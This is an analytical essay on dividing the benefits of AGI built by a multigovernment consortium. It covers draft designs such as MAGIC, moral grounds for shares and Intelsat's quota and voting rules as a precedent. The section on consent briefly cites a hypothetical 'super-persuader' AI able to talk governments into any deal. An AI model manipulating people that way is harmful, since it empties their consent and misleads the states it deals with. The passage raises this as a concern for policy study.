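# Sharing the benefits of AGI built by an international consortium: fair shares, commercial rights and enforcement

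## Joint AGI development and the benefits it could yield

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In its 2018 charter, the company OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a much stricter definition, under which the systems must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The definition matters because a treaty could tie obligations to the date when AGI arrives. In the draft treaty attached to the Forethought note, the founding rules are interim. Permanent rules are due within five years of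 AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived.

An AGI consortium is a body that several governments set up and oversee to develop AGI jointly. None exists, but there are draft designs, older joint ventures in fields such as satellites and particle physics, and a growing number of diplomatic statements. If a consortium succeeded, its members would own something of enormous value and would have to decide how to share it.

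Suppose ten governments form a consortium to build AGI. Each becomes a member, usually by investing money and accepting the rules. The members probably pay a company, called the contractor, to build the technology for them rather than hiring every engineer themselves. The Forethought note suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for this role. The contractor's main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, and copying them costs almost nothing.

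The ten governments can now keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers use the model over a network without holding it and lets the provider monitor them or cut them off. Or they can grant a licence, which is legal permission to use the technology, either to one party only (an exclusive licence) or to many on similar terms (a non-exclusive licence). The governments may also hold equity shares in the consortium, so that a member with 8% of the equity gets 8% of any profit the consortium distributes and, in some designs, 8% of the votes.

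At the end of 2026, private companies make most of these choices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models on the market, keep the weights, set the prices and answer to their own investors. The hardware is concentrated too. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

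Everyone else may still benefit. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) take seriously the possibility that deliberate sharing is unnecessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released models such as Meta's Llama 2, and the price of using leading models through an API has kept falling. If that continues, markets may spread much of the benefit. Abecassis and colleagues reply that customers' access is insecure. A foreign provider can restrict or end its service, and governments may stop companies from publishing weights once open models get close to capabilities that threaten national security.

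A consortium would change who holds that power. Forethought expects an international project to have a better chance than regulated private companies of gaining a monopoly on AGI development, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with the risks. It thinks such a project might also have better security against theft. The drawbacks are less innovation and a greater danger that somebody abuses the concentrated power. Forethought tentatively favours an international project. A monopoly would also affect sharing, because the project would have more to distribute and outsiders would have fewer alternatives if they disliked the terms.

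Governments are some way from trying to develop AGI jointly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called in September for mandatory testing of AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance, and said that AI should not deepen the divide between nations over who benefits. The call seeks oversight of models built by others and does not propose joint development, and the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign it. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued in November, the participating governments reaffirmed a shared interest in advanced AI that is "widely available to all". That phrase settles very little,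 because a model can be widely available at a price that few can pay. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three firms want a self-regulatory organisation similar to the one that oversees US brokers, which would leave the ownership and sale of models unchanged.

### Resources, access and money

"Benefit sharing" is the usual name for deliberate efforts to widen access to what a technology yields. Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits by the stage of AI production they come from: the resources that go into a system, access to the finished system, and the financial proceeds.

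Development resources are computing power ("compute"), training data, skilled people and know-how about training methods. States could, for example, contribute to a shared pool of compute, and users who meet agreed criteria would get time on the machines, a bit like physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Recipients can use compute to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run applications. A provider that offers it through the cloud can later increase or withdraw the allowance. But compute is much less useful without the other resources. Chips do little for a country that lacks the engineers to use them, and engineers can move abroad. Reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022.

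Resources are also expensive to give away, and probably the riskiest thing to give. The recipient may become able to build a dangerous system, or may enter the race at the frontier and add to the pressure on everyone to skimp on testing. If a consortium's members have promised to train frontier models only inside the project, handing out large amounts of training compute also undermines that promise, unless the project keeps the machines and monitors what people run on them.

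Access means use of the finished system, through an application, an API or downloaded weights. The Export-Import Bank of the United States has supported this on a small scale, authorising nearly $8 million in financing between January 2020 and September 2023 so that other countries could buy access to American AI technology. Recipients avoid the whole cost of research and development, and they can build local products on top of the model. They still need electricity, devices and a reliable internet connection, which roughly a third of the world's population lacks. The provider's cost is mostly that of running the model for each additional user, plus any discount it gives. The risk depends heavily on the form of access, because an API provider can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can recall weights once they are public.

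One of the report's examples of sharing financial proceeds is a public fund that buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on compute, API credits or something unrelated to AI, and a payment doesn't in itself give anyone a dangerous system. But the payer gives up whatever it shares, companies have legal duties to their shareholders, and governments have a poor record of generosity. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Money would also arrive later than other benefits, because a consortium could share compute from the day it opens and a model from the day the model works, but it can't share profits before it makes them.

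Which of these a country should want depends on its goals. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states doing the sharing. A government that mainly wants growth could do well with cash or cheap API access. A government that fears dependence gets much less from either, since the provider can turn off the API and the payer can stop the payments. Careful drafting won't remove this conflict, because the power to withdraw access makes an API comparatively safe to share but also gives the provider a means of coercion.

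### Designs on paper

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made one of the most sweeping proposals. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all training runs elsewhere above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10^24 operations, a figure chosen for the models of 2023) and enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies and controls on chips. Hausenloy and colleagues say the benefits should be shared equitably among all signatories.

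The paper calls for "the creation of a mechanism" for sharing the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results to come first, such as medical breakthroughs along the lines of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These are easy to share, because passing a discovery to one more country costs little or nothing. Sharing becomes harder later, when MAGIC has general-purpose systems that can automate a large fraction of economic work, because any profit that goes to one member can't also go to another. On these gains, Hausenloy and colleagues write only that they will "necessitate equitable economic distribution".

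MAGIC gives no formula for dividing the benefits, and "equitable" could mean the same amount for each state, the same for each person, more for those who paid more, or more for those who need more. Claire Dennis, one of MAGIC's three authors, was later a lead author of the 2025 report on benefit sharing, which lists questions of this sort as unanswered. The omission matters more than it might in another design, because security would keep many members away from MAGIC's most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states would still have two strong reasons to join, greater global safety and economic benefits, but the second depends on a share that nobody has defined.

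The Frontier AI Collaborative is a milder idea that need not involve a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of four possible international bodies. It would be a partnership between governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and then distributes it, especially to societies that commercial developers serve badly. One of the paper's models for it is Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative would mainly offer access, at prices the paper calls equitable but does not specify, together with education and infrastructure. Access could also reward states that accept stricter rules on AI.

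Ho and colleagues doubt that a Collaborative would be better than other ways of spending development money, because poor countries face more basic obstacles to benefiting from AI than lack of access. They also acknowledge that spreading general-purpose AI widely may spread dangerous capabilities. They suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, which would leave out some populations regardless of their need.

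The newest of these designs is the blueprint that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. It is for "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and infrastructure but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. It aims to make them less dependent on the United States and China, which are not intended members. The stated goal is competitive frontier models, a lower bar than AGI. The economic argument is that the cost of using AI rises with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it, so countries save money by splitting the training bill. That bill is growing quickly. The blueprint includes a projection, with a warning about its reliability, that the hardware cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20.6 billion in 2028.

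The blueprint describes benefits in more detail than MAGIC does, but in much less detail than a contract would. Members could contribute money, compute, data or talent. In some cases all members would share the licensing rights, and in others each member's rights would depend on its contribution. Abecassis and colleagues take the second idea from CERN's system of proportional contributions, but they acknowledge that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent. They let the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly. Those options would have very different consequences. With an open release, for example, a state that contributed nothing could use the same model as the largest funder.

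The summary of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the same underlying diagnosis: no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but together they can keep some technological agency. In practice, such countries are still hedging. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's permanent representative to the United Nations, explains a policy of sovereign capacity, targeted laws and coalitions that form issue by issue. That policy is compatible with joining a consortium later but doesn't commit Canada to one. Other draft plans include the European Future AI Initiative and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which specifies percentage shares.

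Any of these designs, before a government could sensibly sign it, would need answers to five questions:

- **Who owns the technology?** Patents won't settle this, since leading AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets. An agreement has to cover the weights and the know-how, including whatever the contractor brought with it.
- **Who may sell it?** The seller could be the consortium, the contractor, or any company in a member state that obtains a licence.
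- **Who may use it, and in what form?** A member with API access and a member with a copy of the weights are in very different positions, and countries outside the consortium may have neither.
- **Who is paid, and by what rule?** "Equitably" needs to become a number.
- **Who enforces all this?** Courts can compel a company to honour a contract, but international promises often have no comparable backing, and the state that breaks the rules may be the one with the data centres on its soil.

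## Who has a claim to a share, and why

Turning "equitably" into a number requires a view about who has a claim and how strong it is. A claim here means a moral reason for the consortium to give somebody a share. This is different from bargaining power, because a village with no leverage may have a good claim and get nothing, while a government may get a large share just because the project would fail without a component it supplies.

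In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the "Central Claim" that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, meaning those that transform many areas of life and can create enormous value. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose profits are at stake.) A person without electricity who is legally free to open an account with an AI company has an opportunity but no material benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died for lack of them. Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

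Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for sharing the benefits of technology. People can't enjoy their human rights to health or education without modern technology. Spreading the benefits does a great deal of good at a comparatively small cost. It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they are born, and technology can reduce that unfairness. Inventors draw on a common stock of knowledge and should give something back. The world economy treats many people unjustly, and those who profit from it should help to repair the injustice. Each argument has gaps. The human rights argument, for example, no longer applies once everybody's basic needs are met. But the gaps are in different places, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five together make a solid case, though other considerations could still outweigh it.

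Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rule out only an exclusive right to the benefits, so inventors and investors can still receive more than other people. They say that everyone should get "something significant", which could mean 1% of a consortium's profit or 50%. A more specific answer requires looking at each possible ground for a claim separately, because they favour different people.

### Contribution

Finance ministries will probably find this ground the most natural.

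1. People who put resources into a joint project have a claim to its proceeds, and those who put in more have a claim to more.
2. Some states and firms put money, chips, talent or data into AGI, and others put in nothing.
3. So the contributors have a claim to the proceeds, in proportion to what they put in.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments ran until 2001, is a precedent. Its members invested capital and received returns on it, along with satellite service and technical information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

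The first premise is flawed because "more" has no clear meaning when a project needs several inputs at once. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and requires both one country's money and another country's chip-making machines. Without either, the project yields nothing, so each country can truthfully say that its contribution made a difference of 100, but there is only 100 to share. Mathematical rules for dividing such a surplus exist, but somebody still has to choose one. There are also far more contributors than investors. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) counts workers, users, people who supplied data, public research, energy infrastructure and natural resources in many countries, and concludes that the country hosting a leading AI firm doesn't have the only legitimate claim on its profits.

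Contributors could agree on their shares in advance, as business partners do, without a theory of what each contribution deserves. That works reasonably well between the parties to the contract, though the terms will partly reflect who could most easily walk away. It does nothing for people whose writing ended up in the training data, since nobody invited them to negotiate. The strength of a claim also depends on what the contributor has already been paid. An investor who has had no return yet has a better claim on the profits than a supplier who sold its equipment at a good price.

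### Equal standing

Anyone who thinks the contributors' claims don't use up the whole of the proceeds needs a rule for the remainder. The obvious candidate is equality:

1. Where nobody has a better claim to something than anybody else, equal shares are fair.
2. All persons have equal moral standing, and all states have equal legal standing.
3. So the consortium should start from equal shares, and whoever wants more should give a reason.

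The second premise treats equality between states and equality between people as the same thing, but they lead to very different results. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion. If every state received the same sum and divided it equally among its citizens, each Tuvaluan would get more than 100,000 times as much as each Indian. Equal shares per person would instead give India's government more than 100,000 times as much as Tuvalu's.

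Money, at least, seems better divided by person than by state. The legal equality of states protects small countries from domination by large ones, so it matters for votes and for immunity from interference. It is hard to see why it should entitle a citizen of a small country to more money than a citizen of a large one. States are involved because they sign treaties and run bank accounts, and on this view they hold their citizens' shares in trust. Some states will be bad trustees, which is a practical problem about how to pay people, but their citizens still have a claim to their shares.

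Even among persons, equal standing may not imply equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that equal claims should be satisfied equally, stronger claims more, and weaker claims still to some degree. If Broome is right, equal division is only a default, and a hungry person or a large investor can have a claim to more, but no one's share should fall to zero merely because someone else's claim is stronger.

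### Need

About one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. An argument from need might run as follows:

1. Those who can relieve severe need at a modest cost to themselves should do so, beginning with the worst off.
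2. Whoever controls AGI will be able to relieve a lot of severe need at a modest cost.
3. So people in severe need have a claim on whoever controls AGI, and the worst off have the strongest.

AGI could also create some of the need for a share. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects wages to fall once machines can do everything that workers do. Developing countries could suffer particularly badly, since many compete on cheap labour.

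This still leaves the question of why the consortium in particular should pay. Hungry people have governments of their own, and plenty of rich states and individuals could help them today without building AGI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that when those with the first duty fail, the duty passes to others who can help. That seems right, but it makes the consortium's duty depend on other people's failures, so the duty would shrink if rich governments began giving enough aid.

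Views also differ on where a claim based on need ends. On a "sufficiency" view, everyone should reach some decent minimum, after which need gives nobody a further claim, so a consortium could stop paying once every village had a clinic, a school and a tolerable income. On a "priority" view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, with no cut-off. The consortium would then have to keep paying, although the case for each further payment would get weaker.

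The most demanding version comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. Applied to a consortium, this "difference principle" would let investors keep a high return only to the extent that the project needed it to go ahead and so benefit the world's poorest. But Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a single society, and did not extend it to relations between states. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney think he should have, because they see the world economy, like a domestic one, as a system of cooperation with coercive rules that shapes people's lives whether they choose it or not. Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and David Miller accept principles of global justice but think they are weaker than the domestic ones. Thomas Nagel confines egalitarian justice to people living under a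 common sovereign, but still accepts a minimal duty towards people who face starvation or early death from preventable disease.

The main question is whether principles like Rawls's apply wherever people cooperate, or only where an authority makes and enforces rules over them. The second view might give an AGI consortium less reason to exclude people in non-member states than it gives a trading partner. If the consortium banned frontier training everywhere, as the proposed MAGIC consortium would, those people would live under a coercive rule that others wrote. The consortium wouldn't be a world government, but they could reasonably ask it for a justification that a trading partner would not have to give.

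### Risk without consent

A girl in a village in Azerbaijan has never heard of artificial intelligence. If the arrival of superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears that risk along with the engineers and the shareholders. The example is from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper about systems that greatly outstrip human abilities, and it leads to this argument:

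1. Those who impose a serious risk on others without their consent, in pursuit of a gain, should compensate them or give them part of the gain.
2. The builders of AGI impose a serious risk on everyone alive, and very few of those people have consented.
3. So everyone alive has a claim to part of the gain if things turn out well.

There is some recent evidence for the second premise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including misalignment, weapons and cyberattacks. Even if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. They also judged that nearly every sector was vulnerable. These are judgements, which bias may have inflated, and they concern AI in general. A well-run consortium might be safer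 than a race between companies. If so, its members could say that they have made the girl in Azerbaijan safer than she would otherwise have been. I doubt that settles the matter, because they would still be imposing a risk on her, just as a speeding driver endangers pedestrians even if the car behind is going a little faster.

A harder objection to the first premise is that paying people doesn't make it acceptable to endanger them. Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* examines the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that someone may impose a risk without consent if they commit in advance to compensate fully for any resulting harm. The philosopher Peter Railton objected that compensation then becomes just a price for pursuing one's own ends. A bully who pays his victim in full after every beating still doesn't respect him. Hayenhjelm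 agrees that an offer made beforehand can't justify the risk, but it can persuade people to actually consent, or make the spread of burdens and benefits fairer once something else justifies going ahead. So the girl still has a claim to a share, but granting it wouldn't give the consortium permission to proceed.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, thinks that victims of imposed risks should be compensated for the harm they actually suffer. The paper's example is Jeb, a farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will suffer one. If $1 million is proper compensation for an arm, the airlines could pay all ten million people $1 each for the risk, or pay $1 million to each of the ten victims. Both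 schemes cost $10 million, but under the first Jeb gets only $1 for his arm, which Endörfer thinks is callous.

For the survivable harms of AGI, such as a lost livelihood or a cyberattack on a hospital, Endörfer's conclusion seems right, and it favours a fund that pays victims afterwards. Such a fund could not compensate for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. The only possible compensation for that risk is a share of the benefits if AGI goes well, which is why Bostrom and colleagues give their principle special weight where full compensation after the harm is impossible. Nobody knows how large that share should be, because people disagree about both the probability of disaster and what would make the risk worth taking.

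Who pays compensation also matters. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that few scholars support compensation schemes funded entirely by the state, because taxpayers may cover the losses while companies keep the profits. The exception is when governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A consortium fits this exception almost perfectly, but the same problem arises if its contractor keeps most of the commercial revenue.

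### Common inheritance

Developers train models on an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and the methods they use rest on centuries of mathematics and science. Hence a fifth argument:

1. Those who make a profit from a common stock should return part of it to the people who share the stock.
2. Developers build AGI from humanity's recorded knowledge.
3. That knowledge is an inheritance that everyone alive shares.
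4. So everyone alive has a claim to part of the profit.

International law has a related idea, the common heritage of mankind. This means that some resources, such as deep-seabed minerals, belong to no state and any use of them must benefit everyone. Unlike minerals, knowledge is not used up when people use it.

That difference makes the first premise vulnerable. Nozick argued that people who merely receive the benefits of a public good have no enforceable duty to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into a commercial product, and that having joined a practice that exists for the common good, they should make a fair contribution to it. This reply is only partly convincing, because novelists also make active, commercial use of a common inheritance, the English language, and few people think they should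 pay royalties to all English speakers. Perhaps the relevant difference is that a novel doesn't put other English speakers out of work. If so, the argument from inheritance depends partly on the harm that AGI might do to the people whose work went into it.

The third premise is also open to doubt, since a small child or a fisher on a remote island may not have contributed to the stock. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. They also mention an older tradition, from Thomas Paine to modern theorists, in which natural resources belong to all of humanity. On that view, even someone who never wrote a word has a claim, because data centres use minerals and energy.

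### Universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity

Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing between moral theories. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's existing views, whatever they are, and arrive at three criteria for allocating the gains.

"Universal benefit" means that everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it gets some share, in return for the risk they bore. "Epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity) means that when a tiny fraction of total resources would be enough to satisfy some widely acceptable value, somebody should spend that fraction. Examples are a basic income for every person and better treatment of animals. "Continuity" means keeping enough order for institutions and agreements to survive, and avoiding both extreme concentration of wealth and power and a reshuffle in which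 people's future positions bear little relation to their present ones.

Continuity will appeal more to existing investors than to the poorest people, who might gain from a reshuffle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, so having a few of the poor change places with the rich would do little to satisfy them. That is fair, but someone who thinks present holdings are unjust will still want to know why those holdings should shape the distribution after AGI. Magnanimity is easier to accept, largely because it would cost little.

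### Why sharing could be cheap

An extra $1,000 matters less to a millionaire than to a labourer. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and often model it by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose AGI raises average income in the member states to $1 million a year, and each citizen gives 0.1% of that, or $1,000, to one person who lives on $1,000 a year. In this model, doubling the recipient's income adds about 0.69 (ln 2) to their wellbeing, almost 700 times the roughly 0.001 that the giver loses.

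Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that requires total output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Reaching it would take only about six doublings. In such a world, they argue, it might hardly matter whether a super-rich state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its income, as long as it gave something. Korinek similarly argues that a "small sliver" of the growth in output could compensate workers whose wages fall.

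Diminishing returns also give the parties a selfish reason to agree on sharing before they know who will win. Suppose two blocs have equal chances of building AGI first, and the winner ends up with 100 and the loser with 1. With logarithmic utility, each bloc should value that gamble the same as a certain 10. If they agree that the winner will hand over 10, the outcomes become 90 and 11, and the gamble is worth the same as a certain 31 or so, so both blocs gain from signing. But the agreement is insurance against losing, and a bloc that is sure it will win has no selfish reason to sign. The American government may already think it will probably win, given its lead in computing capacity.

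The reasoning fails more seriously where the leader cares about being ahead. Suppose the leader has 100 and its rival 50, a ratio of two to one. Giving the rival 10 makes it 90 to 60, or one and a half to one. Growth doesn't change this. If the leader has 1,000 and the rival 500, giving away 100 has the same effect on the ratio. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that ordinary people have diminishing returns to power, since most would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. Governments in a military rivalry may not think that way. This objection applies much less to sending money or medicine to a poor country that threatens nobody than to giving a rival chips or model weights.

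Status raises a similar problem, because not everyone can be at the top. Some goods will also stay scarce however productive machines become. Korinek's examples include land and original works of art. The relative price of housing may well rise, and people who want the best house in the city will still care how much their neighbours have.

Rich countries might not share the benefits of AGI even if doing so cost them little. Most already miss the UN's modest target for foreign aid. Korinek adds that governments can redistribute money within a country, but no established institution does so between countries on a large scale.

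### Can a division be fair without a vote?

Suppose the consortium's members meet in private, carefully consider all five grounds, and adopt a generous division that gives the people excluded from the decision good clinics and a decent income. Do those people still have a reason to complain?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology, though they think such a right probably exists too. The distinction is useful because a country can have one without the other. It may receive a large payment without having a vote, or it may have a vote but be outvoted.

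Bostrom and colleagues list three reasons to value political participation, and the first two concern how well the benefits are divided. First, participants supply information. A health ministry in Malawi, for example, knows better than a committee in Washington whether its hospitals need AI diagnosis or a reliable power supply. Second, participation helps ensure that a decision reflects everyone's interests. A very capable AI might someday do both better than voters could. The third reason is that taking part may be valuable in itself, and a better forecast of people's preferences wouldn't replace that.

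Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that giving every person a veto would block every project that affects many people, but anything less falls short of informed consent as doctors understand it. Häggström instead wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference, as Daily Maverick reported, that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries". The proposed designs fall well short of both standards. Forethought's would give countries other than the United States real influence over only a small number of decisions, on the theory that this would secure most of the advantages of an international project.

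Consent could also become less meaningful as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A consortium with such a system could get every government to sign, but the signatures would be little evidence of real consent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting consent as valid only if the weaker party had a capable AI adviser of its own.

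A vote seems to matter most where the grounds for a share conflict. Nearly all of them support some minimum for everyone, so a consortium could probably set that minimum without a global vote and without doing anyone a serious injustice. Above the minimum, someone has to decide how much weight to give need relative to investment, and there is no formula that all reasonable people accept. If the members decide this alone, they are judging their own case, even if the division they choose is generous.

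### Three cases

The first case is a small, rich country that makes a machine nobody else can make. The Netherlands is close to this because it is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are essential for producing the most advanced chips. Forethought would make it a founding member for its place in the chip supply chain, along with Japan, South Korea and Germany. Since the project would fail without the machine, the Dutch could claim to have contributed the whole value of AGI, but several other countries could claim the same. *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public private consortium* notes that ASML depends in turn on foreign suppliers, including American ones. Customers have also already paid ASML for its machines. The Netherlands has a good claim to something extra if it gives up sales to customers outside the consortium or invests public money. On the other four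 grounds, its claim is no stronger than anyone else's and sometimes weaker, because it has only about 0.2% of the world's population and few of its people are in severe need. If it secured 10% of the profits, that would mostly be due to its bargaining power. A large contribution does not guarantee membership either, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Forethought's plan leaves it out.

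A poor country with 200 million people and no AI industry is in the opposite position. It has little or no claim based on contribution, though it may have some if its miners dug the minerals or its workers labelled the data. Every other ground supports it. Its people have the same standing as anyone else, bear the same risk of extinction, share in the same inheritance, and need the money more. They also have no means of making anyone pay. An arrangement based on contracts alone would give them nothing, the result Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim most clearly rules out. However, the claim to a share belongs to the people, so a government that would steal the money can't invoke it for itself.

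The hardest case is a state that closed its own AI programme so that the consortium could be the only developer. If it did so in return for a promised share, it is owed that share, and breaking the promise would be worse than never having made it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes benefit sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront to sign. Without a promise, the state can still argue that closing its programme was a contribution. It gave up possible profit and some security, and made the race less dangerous for everyone else.

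Paying states to stop their own AGI programmes raises two difficulties. First, states might start programmes just to sell their closure, so it would be safer to pay a state for continued, verified restraint than for the size of the programme it shut down. Second, if building AGI imposes a wrongful risk on the world, stopping is only the state's duty, and we don't usually pay people to stop endangering their neighbours. The consortium's members are badly placed to make this second objection, because they are still building AGI, their project puts the state that stopped at risk, and they would keep the profits from an activity they had asked it to give up.

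## Ownership and votes in proportion to investment

Contribution is the easiest of these grounds to write into a treaty, because nobody has to measure need or put a price on a programme that another state gave up. Each member owns the fraction of the project that it pays for, and receives votes and profits in proportion. Governments used roughly this arrangement for Intelsat, which they founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of commercial communications satellites. The most detailed plan for an AGI consortium uses Intelsat's rules as its model.

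### Intelsat's first rules

The United States could have built the satellites alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, and it ordered the first satellite before any government had signed the founding agreement. According to Forethought's 2025 history, the American government wanted partners mainly because a shared system that reached poor countries would be a Cold War propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

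The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), an official printing of the 1964 treaty, sets out the terms. Each of the 19 countries listed at the start had a quota, a single percentage that fixed its share of the costs, ownership, votes and revenue. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the listed quotas add up to 100% only if it is 61.0%.) The negotiators estimated that the system would cost $200 million to build, so the United States owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. A late payer owed 6% interest and lost its rights after three months. If the project ran over budget, a member could refuse to pay more, but its quota would shrink as others paid in its place.

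Members got returns on their investment, satellite service, technical information, a chance to win contracts and the right to run their own ground stations.

The quotas reflected expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A formula that sounds neutral can therefore favour the largest member, depending on what it counts.

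Still, tying ownership to use has the advantage that high prices don't move money from one member to another. A member that accounts for 5% of the use pays 5% of the charges and, as the owner of 5%, gets back 5% of any return those charges produce. A country that owned 1% of an AGI consortium but bought 5% of its services would pay in much more than it got back, and the difference would go to members that own more than they use.

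Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could win any vote on them. COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the whole system, which gave one company a lot of power. But the United States couldn't hold a valid meeting by itself, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5% of the votes.

A stricter rule applied to fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's own fee. A proposal needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total at the start. The other members had only 39 points between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, but the United States also needed about a third of the others' votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members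 were deadlocked for 60 days over certain decisions needed to get the first global system running, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points, which those three countries could supply. Britain, with 8.4, could not quite do so alone. According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously anyway.

Countries that joined after the original 19 could together hold at most 17%, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of its original 61.0%, or about 50.6%. India, Nigeria and Pakistan, which joined in 1965, had to share the 17% with every other newcomer.

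### From 61% to 40%

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 treaty obliged the American government to convene a conference on permanent rules. The treaty also required those rules to open membership to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy.

According to Forethought, everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore wanted to settle the permanent rules later, when they would be stronger, while the Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up influence afterwards. The target date for the permanent rules was January 1970, but they didn't take effect until February 1973. The delay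 suited the Americans because the interim rules stayed in force until then.

Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) and its companion operating agreement, each member's investment share equalled its share of actual use, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March, and members whose share had risen paid those whose share had fallen. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much that governor's country had invested. Any excess was split equally among the other governors.

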